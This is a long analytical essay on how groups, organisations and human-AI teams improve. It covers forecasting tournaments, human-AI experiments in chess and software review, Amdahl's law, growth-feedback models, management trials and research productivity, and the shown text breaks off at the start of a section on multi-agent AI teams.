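From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a contest in forecasting world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead one entrant, the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a country leaving the euro. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams that could share news and criticise each other's reasoning. Tetlock reported that the teams were 23% more accurate than the volunteers working alone in the first year. The project then put its best 2% of forecasters into teams together, and their accuracy improved by about half. Teamwork doesn't explain all of that improvement, because these forecasters also had a year's practice and were proud of having been chosen.

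Teams gained mostly in breadth. A forecaster who followed African elections could learn about central banks from a teammate, and someone could notice that a question closed a month earlier than the others thought. The project mainly compared teams with typical individuals, so its headline figures don't measure how often a team beat its own best member.

Part of the project's success came from statistics, and it illustrates how a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. Suppose two forecasters both start by thinking an event has an even chance. Each then finds a different piece of evidence, and each moves to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is still 70%. But there are now two independent reasons to expect the event, so someone who knew both would multiply the odds:

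7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or about 84%

For this reason, the project often made its combined forecasts more extreme than the average. But if both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would have been right, and the adjustment would have made the forecast worse. Someone designing a forecasting team therefore has to know where its members got their information as well as what they concluded.

### Ten minutes each

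Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people can solve a problem when each sees only a small part of it. The test is relevant to problems that seem hard to divide, such as working out general relativity. If people could cut any piece of thinking into short steps that strangers could carry out, a large enough organisation could do the work of one person who had thought about a subject for decades.

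In a 2018 experiment by Ought, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in a relay. Each worked for ten minutes, left notes and code for the next person, and didn't return. Some relays solved their puzzles, but a good programmer could have solved them alone, so the relays solved nothing harder than one person could. They probably also got less done than one person would have in the same time. If each person spends four of the ten minutes reading notes, a six-person relay does 36 minutes of new work in an hour.

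Ought used the relays to test whether work could be divided this way at all, so it would be unfair to judge them by whether they beat good programmers. They show that people can pass along a small problem whose state fits into a page of notes, but not that anyone could have handed over Einstein's half-formed ideas about gravity every ten minutes for eight years.

### Discussion linked by software

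Most of the groups described so far were either small enough to hold a discussion or so large that members could only vote and post comments. In an article for Big Think, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg writes that a good discussion needs four to seven people, and that by ten or twelve it turns into a series of monologues. His company, Unanimous AI, develops software meant to remove this limit by dividing a large group into small ones and adding an AI agent to each. The agents pass points between conversations, choosing those most likely to challenge the people who hear them, but Rosenberg says they don't add information of their own.

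This method directly addresses the problem that spoils brainstorming, since dozens of people can speak at once and still hear the best of what others have said. Groups of 35 randomly selected people reportedly averaged 128 on an IQ test taken this way, compared with 100 for the average individual and 115 for a method that pooled separate answers. Rosenberg says the groups consistently outperformed every one of their members.

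That last claim is the important one, and it doesn't fit easily with the others. A score of 128 is at the 97th percentile, so about 3% of people score higher. The chance that a random group of 35 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.97^35 ≈ 66%

About two groups in three should therefore have had a member who could beat the group. Perhaps the participants were less varied than the general population, or didn't try very hard when working alone. Either would make the software look better than it is.

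In a 2026 preprint, groups of 25 basketball fans predicted 50 games against the bookmakers' points spread and were right 62% of the time. The prediction market Polymarket was right 55% of the time on the same games. If the fans made one prediction per game, they got 31 right, three or four more than Polymarket. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 31 right about 6% of the time.

Rosenberg and colleagues at Unanimous AI and Carnegie Mellon University ran these studies, and the company has a commercial interest in the results. An independent trial could give each group's best member the same problems and the same amount of time as the group, then count the problems that only the group solved. If the agents choose which arguments people hear, the trial should also check how much of the improvement comes from the agents' choices.

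## Whether people become the bottleneck in human-computer teams

In Unanimous AI's groups, people do the thinking and software relays it between them. Many human-computer teams now leave part of the thinking to the machine. As the machine gets better at its part, people may start to hold the team back, either because the machine has to wait for them or because they overrule it when it is right.

### The part that doesn't speed up

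Suppose a laboratory takes 100 hours to design a component. People spend 10 of those hours deciding what the component must do and checking the result, and computers spend the other 90 running simulations. Then the laboratory buys computers that run the simulations 20 times faster, in 4.5 hours. The job now takes 14.5 hours, which is about 6.9 times faster than before. Even if the simulations took no time, the people would still need their 10 hours, so the job could never be more than 10 times faster.

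Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If machines do a share p of the original work and become s times faster at it,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the laboratory, p is 0.9 and s is 20, so the overall speed-up is 6.9. Doubling the computers' speed to 40 times the original would raise it only to 8.2.

Amdahl's law also limits how often an organisation can improve itself. If redesigning a department takes a year and people have to do a tenth of the work, no computer can bring the time below about five weeks.

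John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster machines usually take on bigger jobs. If the laboratory kept its computers busy for the full 90 hours, it could run 20 times as many simulations and do about 18 times as much work in the same 100 hours, well above Amdahl's limit of 10. But this assumes that the people's work doesn't grow. If someone has to read every result, 20 times as many simulations mean 20 times as much reading, and the people are the bottleneck again.

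### Chess with a computer at your side

By the late 1990s, chess grandmasters were playing each other with computers at their side. *The Rise and Fall*, a web history of these contests, lists Viswanathan Anand as the winner three times in a row from 1999 to 2001. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, which people could enter in any combination with other players or computers.

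*The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) recounts how teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. More surprisingly, the winners were two American amateurs using three computers at once. They beat grandmasters who understood chess better and rivals with more computing power because they were very good at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat either a strong computer alone or a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

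The story strongly favours better organisation, but it comes from one tournament, in which luck played some part, and the result depended on how good chess programs were in 2005. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins's review of a later book by Kasparov, quotes Kasparov's summary of the whole contest between people and machines: people were better for thousands of years, machines competed weakly for a few decades, the two sides struggled for a few years, and machines will be better for the rest of history.

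That summary compares machines with people playing alone, but a weaker player can still help a stronger one. Human help probably stopped making programs play better during the 2010s, but the evidence for a date is poor. Freestyle teams chose their own programs and hardware, so their results don't compare the same program with and without a human partner.

A human partner would stop helping once they introduced more mistakes than they caught. Suppose a program makes 50 bad moves in every 1,000. Its partner catches 30 of them but also spoils about 10 good moves by overruling the program. The team makes about 30 bad moves, 20 fewer than the program would make alone. Now suppose a newer program makes only 5 bad moves in 1,000. The same partner catches 3 of them and still spoils about 10 good moves, so the team makes about 12. This team plays better than the old one, but the program would play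 better without the partner.

Once that happens, the best process for choosing moves has no people in it. People can still write the programs and decide which one to use, but further gains in play come from a better machine, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

### The better of the two alone

Researchers have run many experiments on whether the same thing happens outside chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and her colleagues compared the combination with whichever did better alone, much as psychologists compare a group with its best member.

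On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary). Compared with people alone, it did better, by 0.64 standard deviations. Both results can be true at once, as they are for the second chess team. An employer who checks only whether AI helps the staff may never find out that the AI would have done better alone.

The average conceals large differences. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same procedure for different tasks:

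| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

These results suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People could tell when the AI was wrong about the birds, but they judged the reviews little better than chance, so they had no sound basis for disagreeing with it there.

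The kind of task mattered too. The combination lost by 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results concerned creative tasks, and the gain could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was unlikely to be. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no clear difference.

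The experiments don't show that people always make a better machine perform worse, because they mostly tested one rather poor way of organising a team. In more than 95% of the systems, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and the person made the final decision after the AI gave its advice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations gained 0.22 on average, but with so few results the true effect could be a loss. The experiments also left out tasks that neither people nor machines could do alone, which is where Engelbart most hoped for gains. All of the AI systems date from before mid-2023, so AI is probably now better than people at more tasks.

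### An AI in place of a colleague

Later experiments tested AI in work closer to an ordinary job. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, gave professionals at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company, real product-development problems. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. In the published version, which covers 791 professionals, people working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it.

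A company could take this as a reason to use smaller teams. The result doesn't show whether the people were a bottleneck, because no group consisted of AI alone. The professionals may have added nothing to the proposals or a great deal, depending on how good the AI's proposals would have been without them.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly paired each with another person or an AI agent. Partners shared a workspace where they could chat, write text, and choose or generate images. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was human. The AI ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could do everything a person could except submit a finished advertisement.

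People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs. But because a human pair has two workers, by this count it produced about a third more than one person with an AI. Independent raters preferred the text from the human-AI teams and the images from the human pairs. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike, which would be a disadvantage for any organisation that relies on many different ideas. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

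People's way of working changed more than their results. Those with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits, so they spent more time giving instructions. Human pairs who chatted in a friendly way tended to produce more, but human-AI teams with more friendly conversation tended to produce less, and at lower quality. Those teams did better when people stuck to the task. Ju and Aral didn't randomly assign how people talked, so the people who chatted may have differed in other respects. Still, the result supports Kasparov's view that process matters, and suggests that a process that works well for people won't necessarily work in a team with machines.

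Programmers seem to have changed their habits in a similar way. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *GenAI and the nature of work* (2025) describes developers who got access to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. The share of their activity spent on coding rose by 5.4%, and the share spent on project management fell by 10%. The researchers inferred that developers were asking each other for help less often. Fewer requests for help save colleagues' time, but may also mean that fewer people know how each part of a program works.

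### More code than people can read

Software companies are the best place to look for a human bottleneck, because they record each stage of the work. Developers propose a change to a program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before anyone adds the change to the main code. If AI makes changes much easier to write, inspection has to speed up too, or uninspected changes will pile up.

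*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. The average developer's monthly submissions roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month, He, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. They were more confident that AI raised output than of the exact amount, because the company had not assigned the tools at random.

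The reviewers couldn't keep up, because the company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the number of pull requests also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer commented on roughly as many pull requests as before and approved many more without comment.

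It isn't clear that this did any harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary. But reviewers may have been catching rare, serious faults that take years to appear, or keeping the code simple enough for others to change later, and the measurements would not show either benefit. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on how much developers could spend on it.

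Evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI received no explicit review before projects closed them.

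Reviewing is one of several stages between writing code and delivering a program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to measure how much of the gain in coding from AI tools reaches released software. They compared people who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool up to the latest autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more new versions.

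Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with people's effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and people's effort stays the same, their best-fitting figures give

output of the next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The first AI tools, which only completed lines of code as developers typed, multiplied the number of lines by about 3.3. The formula predicts that developers would then change 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Even if the number of lines grew without limit, the number of files changed would rise to only 1.59 times its old level. As in the laboratory example, the benefit has a limit, but here more machine output always helps a little.

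The model is rough, and it assumes that people don't move their time to the stage that needs it most. The 30% figure also leaves out any effect of the newest autonomous agents on releases, because Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure it. The newer agents did better at the middle stages than the formula predicts, because they can do some of that work themselves.

### Removing the limit or moving it

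An organisation can reduce the share of work that people do by dropping checks that find nothing, automating others, or having people inspect a sample. Amdahl's law shows how much this could speed up the work.

| Share of the original work left to people | Speed-up with machines 20 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 100 |

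When people do 10% of the work, halving their share helps more than doubling the machines' speed does. Doubling the machines' speed brings the team's overall speedup to only 8.2 times. This is an argument for better organisational design, and it gets stronger as machines improve. But the last few per cent of human work may be the hardest to remove, and they limit how fast the whole team can go.

The company that He and colleagues studied raised its limit by moving review to machines. It didn't return to its old speed everywhere, because pull requests that still needed careful human review still took longer than before. Its managers also now had to decide which changes could safely skip human review. Demirer and colleagues similarly saw the bottleneck shift to later stages across three generations of tools as AI took over earlier ones.

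Some of the later stages lie outside the organisation. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were releasing more new apps, but that total use of new apps hadn't increased. Perhaps the additional apps were poor, or perhaps people need time to discover good ones, a delay that a company can't fix by reorganising its programmers.

The two software studies give different explanations for why the gains from AI grew over time, and the difference matters a great deal for the organisational route. In the company study, He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by only about 12% on first using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. They linked this growth to experience with the tools, and compared it with earlier computers, which paid off only after companies had reorganised their work. Demirer and colleagues found that gains from newer tools grew around the time of major model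 launches, and thought better models explained most of the growth. The data in the company study couldn't separate the two explanations, as He and colleagues acknowledged, because developers were gaining experience just as the models improved. If better models explain most of the growth, the companies were mainly benefiting from improvements made elsewhere.

### What people still add

People who want to keep humans in these teams argue that humans supply judgement, knowledge and goals that machines lack. The experiments provide the most evidence about judgement. It clearly helped with the bird photographs, and the human pairs' better images suggest that people had some advantage in judgement in 2024. But both results depend on how good the machine was at the time, and the chess example shows that human judgement that once helped can start to make results worse as machines improve.

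Demirer and colleagues' finding that AI and human effort depend on each other looks like stronger support, but it has a similar weakness. It shows that output suffers in today's software projects when people don't keep up with the machines. We can't tell from the data whether a machine would do badly at a given stage or whether nobody has tried using one there yet. The company's move to automated review suggests that at least some stages are of the second kind.

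The evidence for the value of knowledge is weaker. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code that the company had started since 2022. In older code the rise was about 12%, which could have been due to chance. Old programs are full of decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down, so an experienced developer may know things that the AI cannot find out. The newer code also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference instead. If missing knowledge is the cause, a company could reduce the problem by recording the reasons for its decisions, as Engelbart wanted organisations to do.

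A machine that is better than people at everything may still need someone to tell it what they want. If the laboratory's staff could describe the component they wanted in an hour and leave the rest to machines, they would do 1% of the original work and the limit would rise to 100. But people often find out what they want only by looking at results. They may reject one design, like part of another, and then change their minds about the component's purpose. The more designs the machines produce, the more people have to review. None of these experiments measured how much of this goal-setting people can hand over to machines, because the researchers or the employer had already decided what would count as success.

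## Whether improvements in organisation compound

The work people still do limits how quickly an organisation can finish each round of improvement. Whether the organisation's improvement takes off also depends on how much each round speeds up the next.

### A model of feedback

Let A be an organisation's ability, measured on a scale where it starts at 1. Suppose it grows at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^p

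The constant c is the rate of improvement at the start. The exponent p measures how strongly present ability affects the speed of further improvement. If ability doubles, the organisation improves 2^p times as fast, which is about 1.4 times for p = 0.5, twice for p = 1 and four times for p = 2.

| p | Ability when ct = 0.9 | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
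| 1 | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The doubling times are in units of 1/c. If the organisation initially improves by 10% a year, one unit is ten years and the second column shows its ability after nine years. When p is 1, ability grows like money at compound interest. When p is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and with p = 2 the formula gives infinite ability after ten years. No real organisation would reach infinite ability, because it would run out of something the model ignores, such as electricity or customers. But a self-reinforcing takeoff does require p to stay above 1 for a fairly long time.

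Unlike the multiplication factor k, p takes time into account. Suppose a firm gains 10 points every year. Each gain is as large as the last, so k is 1. But p is 0, because getting better hasn't made the firm improve any faster.

Nobody can estimate p from a single gain, however large. A firm that becomes 20% better should then improve about 10% faster than before if p is 0.5, and 44% faster if p is 2. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the pace of improvement before and after the gain, and checking that nothing external, such as faster computers, changed c in the meantime.

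### A trial in Indian textile firms

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a rare randomised experiment on how companies are run. The researchers gave some plants at large Indian textile firms free consulting on management practices and compared them with a control group. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, as the advised plants improved quality and efficiency and held less stock. Within three years, the firms that had received the advice were opening more plants.

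Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had mostly lacked the information to do something so profitable sooner. Competition hadn't driven the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because the better-managed ones had too little managerial time to expand.

The plants gained 17% in a year without anyone inventing a new machine, which is good evidence that organisation matters. But the consultants introduced practices that were already standard elsewhere. A firm can catch up with the best existing practice only once, and after that somebody has to discover something better.

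In an earlier version of the study, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) reported that the plants used computers more because the new practices required them to collect and analyse data. This might have led to further gains, since a plant that records every fault can find out which repairs work and so may become better at choosing its next improvement.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control group. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. The most common explanations for dropping a practice included a manager leaving and the directors not having time.

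If the plants had become much better at improving themselves, they should have kept adding practices and pulled further ahead. They did copy what worked from one plant to another, which is a form of reinvestment. But much of what they had learned seems to have been lost when particular people left, a little like in atucker's robotics team, which had hardly any knowledge beyond what its members remembered.

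Forgetting changes the model as well. Losing half of something over nine years is a loss of about 7.4% a year. Suppose an organisation with p = 0.5 starts out improving by 15% a year but forgets 7.5% of its ability every year. It stops growing when the two are equal:

0.15 × √A = 0.075 × A, so A = 4

If it had forgotten nothing, the same organisation would have kept improving indefinitely, though more and more slowly. The numbers are only illustrative, since a plant that drops half its practices hasn't necessarily lost half its ability. Still, an organisation has to spend part of its effort keeping the improvements it has made, and Engelbart's mousetrap company would too.

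The trial is evidence about what happens when a company reorganises in the ordinary way, but it isn't a fair test of Engelbart's whole plan. The consultants taught practices for running a textile plant, and didn't set up a C group to look for better ways of finding improvements.

### Growing by hiring

Successful organisations usually reinvest their gains by hiring people. The software engineer Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, warned in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing staff have to stop and teach the newcomers, and everybody then has more colleagues to coordinate with. Among n people there are

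n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs, so 5 people have 10 links between them, 10 people have 45 and 50 people have 1,225.

Suppose everyone in a team works 40 hours a week and has to spend half an hour of it with each colleague. A team of 20 then has 610 hours a week left for other work, and a team of 40 has 820. The 41st person adds nothing to that total, and each hire after that reduces it. A team of 60 has only 630 hours left, and at 81 people the meetings take up the entire week.

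Managers avoid most of this by dividing people into teams. A hundred people who all deal with each other have 4,950 links. If they work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, they have 495. Organisational design alone therefore removes nine-tenths of the links, but a programmer who needs something from another team now has to go through two leaders, either of whom may misunderstand the request or have reasons to leave part of it out.

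### Companies and cities

The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West looked for such effects in data on cities and companies. *Bigger Cities Do More with Less*, their article in Scientific American, reports that when a city's population doubles, wages and patents per head rise by about 15% on average. In companies, income and assets per employee seem to fall as the number of employees grows. *Cities are superlinear, companies are not*, a post quoting a summary of West's research on 22,000 companies, gives a ratio of 4/5 for how income and assets grow with the number of employees. The ratio makes most sense as an exponent, because ScaleUpNation reports from the same research that companies with ten times as many employees have 6.2 times the net income, and 10^0.8 is about 6.3.

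Profit per employee therefore falls by 38% with each tenfold increase in staff. West attributes this to an administrative burden that outgrows the savings from size, until a company is so expensive to run that a modest shock can put it out of business. The Santa Fe Institute's *What Cities Can Tell Us About Companies* (2011) cites General Motors, which seemed to stand for American expertise when West arrived in the United States in 1961 but later needed $50 billion from the government to survive.

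Profit is a poor measure of ability, though. On ScaleUpNation's figures, sales per employee fall by only 5% when the staff grows tenfold. A company that sells $100 of goods for every $90 it spends will lose half its profit if its sales fall by 5% and its costs stay the same. And if all the companies in an industry become more efficient and cut their prices, customers benefit and profits may not rise.

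The figures also compare large companies with small ones, often in different businesses, rather than following one company as it grows or reorganises. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021), which West co-wrote, acknowledged that fundamental debates about how size affects growth had persisted. Benthall, who was interested in the most successful organisations, objected instead that falling profit per employee doesn't stop them from reaching their goals. These organisations command thousands of people and do very well for their shareholders.

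Cities look much more promising for the organisational route, because they show that larger human groups don't have to become less productive. *Urban Scaling* (2026) reproduces a growth equation by Bettencourt and his colleagues whose main term has the same form as the model above, with a city's growth depending on its population raised to a power. A 15% gain per head from doubling the population corresponds to an exponent of about 1.2. If p were 1.2, growth would accelerate, but very gently at first. Ability at ct = 0.9 would be 2.7, compared with 2.5 for p = 1. Starting from growth of 2% a year, the formula would take 250 years to reach infinity.

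However, the exponent for cities probably doesn't measure the ability to improve. *Urban Scaling* gives American data in which new patents grow as the 1.27 power of population and private employment in research and development as the 1.34 power. When a city's population doubles, patents per head rise by 21% and research jobs per head by 27%, so each researcher produces about 5% fewer patents. The figures come from different years, and a difference this small could easily be noise. But they suggest that big cities are more inventive because they have more researchers per head, many of whom presumably moved there from elsewhere. A whole country can't gain in that way. Serious crime also rises faster than population, with an exponent of 1.16.

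### Do small teams find the new directions?

As an organisation grows, it may become more productive at refining known ideas and less able to find new ones. James Evans, who later helped write the argument for an explosion of societies, tested this with Wu and Wang in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). The study covered more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and *Nature* published a final version in 2019.

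They used a disruption index, which scores a paper by how later authors cite it. If N₁ later papers cite it but none of its references, N₂ cite it together with at least one of its references, and N₃ cite only the references, then

D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

The score, D, runs from −1 to 1. A high score means the paper replaced the work it built on, and a negative score means it mainly developed that work. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 120 cite only the references. Then D is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2.

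Larger teams got more citations but lower disruption scores. Single-author papers were as likely as five-author papers to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. About two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for the subject of the work. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas. This looked like strong evidence that growth makes it harder for a group to change direction.

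In October 2026, Huang and Xie, in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argued that most of the effect came from the index itself. Larger teams cite more references, which can lower D even when the discovery is the same. Suppose the paper in the example above had cited twenty more references. If 20 of the 60 papers that cited only the new paper also cite one of the additions, and another 200 papers cite only the additions, D becomes (40 − 40)/400, or zero. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those in single-author papers, disruption rose with team size. It also rose with team size on a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results.

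Wu's group replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), showing that the new measure often fails to identify papers that develop earlier work. Of 511 papers that won Nobel Prizes, the old index classed 107 as developing earlier work, and the new one classed all but one of those as disruptive. This happens because most papers have many obscure references. Later authors rarely cite these references, so they can't often cite them together with the new paper, and the measure counts them as predecessors that the paper has replaced.

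That is a serious problem for the new measure, but it doesn't show that the original finding was right. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams more often produced work in the bottom 5% of disruption scores. A large team could do that and still produce as much highly disruptive work as a small one. The two groups of researchers also disagree on whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer, which should be possible to settle by counting. An earlier reanalysis, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), found that teams of 25 were more disruptive than pairs by only 0.09 standard deviations, which it described as the level of noise. The true effect of team size may be small in either direction.

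Even if Wu and his colleagues were right in 2017, an organisation could respond by keeping its research teams small as it grows. But this may not be enough. They found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because reviewers prefer safe proposals or because a team that has promised a result feels obliged to deliver it.

### Science as a whole

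The scientific community is the largest group of people whose job is to find improvements, so it ought to show whether improvement gets easier with practice. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that in several industries research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity in chips has fallen by 7% a year (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020).

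In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues objected that the result depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. But if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose 64,197-fold, because chips in 2014 were gaining transistors 1,155,546 times faster than in 1971.

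Both descriptions fit the same history, and the growth model can combine them. Percentage growth stayed about constant, so the number of transistors on a chip also rose about 1,155,546-fold. Each researcher, meanwhile, was adding 64,197 times as many transistors a year. The exponent p is the power that turns the first number into the second:

1,155,546^p = 64,197, so p ≈ 0.79

This calculation is rough because it uses transistors per chip to measure the industry's ability, which may be wrong, and assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the work done. If researchers get in each other's way, p is higher, but it stays below 1 as long as the additional researchers contributed anything. So progress in chips did help produce further progress, but not enough to sustain steady percentage growth without more and more researchers.

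An exponent of 0.79 still allows enormous progress. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, then by the same formula the number of transistors on a chip would have grown about 700-fold by 2014. That is far less than a million-fold, but it would be a very good result in most industries.

Gwern Branwen, who raised the puzzle of why companies don't clone themselves, argued in an online debate about West's companies that diminishing returns don't rule out exponential growth or great breakthroughs. They mean only that each extra unit of effort yields less than the previous one. Branwen thought that scientific achievement, adjusted for population, had been falling since about the 1890s, yet the following century was extraordinary for science. Similarly, people first used computers for problems such as simulating hydrogen bombs. When students and ordinary businesses later got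 them too, the average use became less important, but the total benefit grew immensely.

Branwen was right that diminishing returns are compatible with a vast total gain, but they are much harder to reconcile with a sudden takeoff. Bloom and colleagues explain that exponential growth has continued because large increases in research effort offset falling research productivity. They estimate that the American economy must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. At that pace it would need 16 times as many researchers in 52 years, and eventually there won't be enough people unless machines can do the research.

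Guzey and colleagues dispute the estimate for the whole economy because they think it relies on a terrible measure of innovation. They also point out that a study of one technology can miss the arrival of the next. A study of vacuum tubes in the 1930s might have found progress slowing, but it could not have included the transistor. Research could be getting harder within every field but easier overall, if earlier discoveries make it easier to open new fields. Bloom and his co-authors looked at the whole economy as well as single industries because of this possibility.

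### Reorganisations that sped up discovery

The industrial research laboratory was an organisational invention. From the 1870s, Thomas Edison and the German dye makers employed groups of people whose regular job was to invent things. In Engelbart's terms, these were permanent B groups. Other industries copied the idea, and some of what the laboratories invented made later laboratories more productive. For example, Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor in 1947, and engineers now design chips on computers built from transistors.

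The scientific method is an even better example of C work for Engelbart's side, because it improves the search for improvements in almost any subject. Journals let strangers check a result and build on it. Random assignment lets researchers find out whether a treatment works without understanding everything else about the patient. Bloom and his colleagues used the same technique on textile plants, so a method from science helped to show which ways of organising a factory are worth paying for.

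These examples show that a better organisation can raise the rate of improvement for a very long time, but they are weaker evidence that p is above 1. A research laboratory could double the pace of invention without making it easier to invent something better than a research laboratory. About two centuries passed between the first scientific journals and Edison's laboratory. Over the same period the population also grew much larger, richer and better educated, so it's hard to say how much of the faster progress came from organisation.

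Open-source software allows a much quicker cycle. In April 2005 Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, began writing Git, a program that keeps track of changes to code. Within days he was using Git to manage Git's own code. Git lets thousands of programmers work on separate copies of a project and merge the results, which changes who can work together and how they combine their work. Git's own developers have had these advantages for more than twenty years.

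Most of Git's basic design dates from its first months, and later versions have mainly made it faster, safer and easier to use. If Git had made its developers several times better at improving Git, they should have replaced that design at shorter and shorter intervals. Perhaps they didn't because Torvalds got it nearly right the first time, or perhaps so many people now depend on it that changing it would be too disruptive.

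## Teams of AI agents compared with a single stronger model

When a company reorganises, its people also learn, leave and notice they're being watched, so it's hard to tell how much of any change came from the new structure. AI agents allow a cleaner test, like the one described for a firm with 1,000 copies of a model. Researchers can change either how the agents are organised or the model while keeping the other fixed, and repeat the comparison as often as the budget allows.

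### Four ways to arrange a team

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and exchange results. The agents often run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. Most systems use one or more of four designs.

- A lead agent splits up the task, gives each part to a worker and combines what comes back.
- Several agents attempt the task independently, and a vote picks the most common answer.
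- Agents debate, reading each other's answers and revising their own over several rounds.
- A chain of specialists passes the work along. One agent might plan a program, the next write it and the last test it.

Developers measure a team's computing use in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Every message between agents uses tokens twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it.

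### Voting at every step

Suppose an agent has to carry out 1,000 steps in a row, gets each one right 99% of the time, and ruins the job with a single mistake. Its chance of finishing is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

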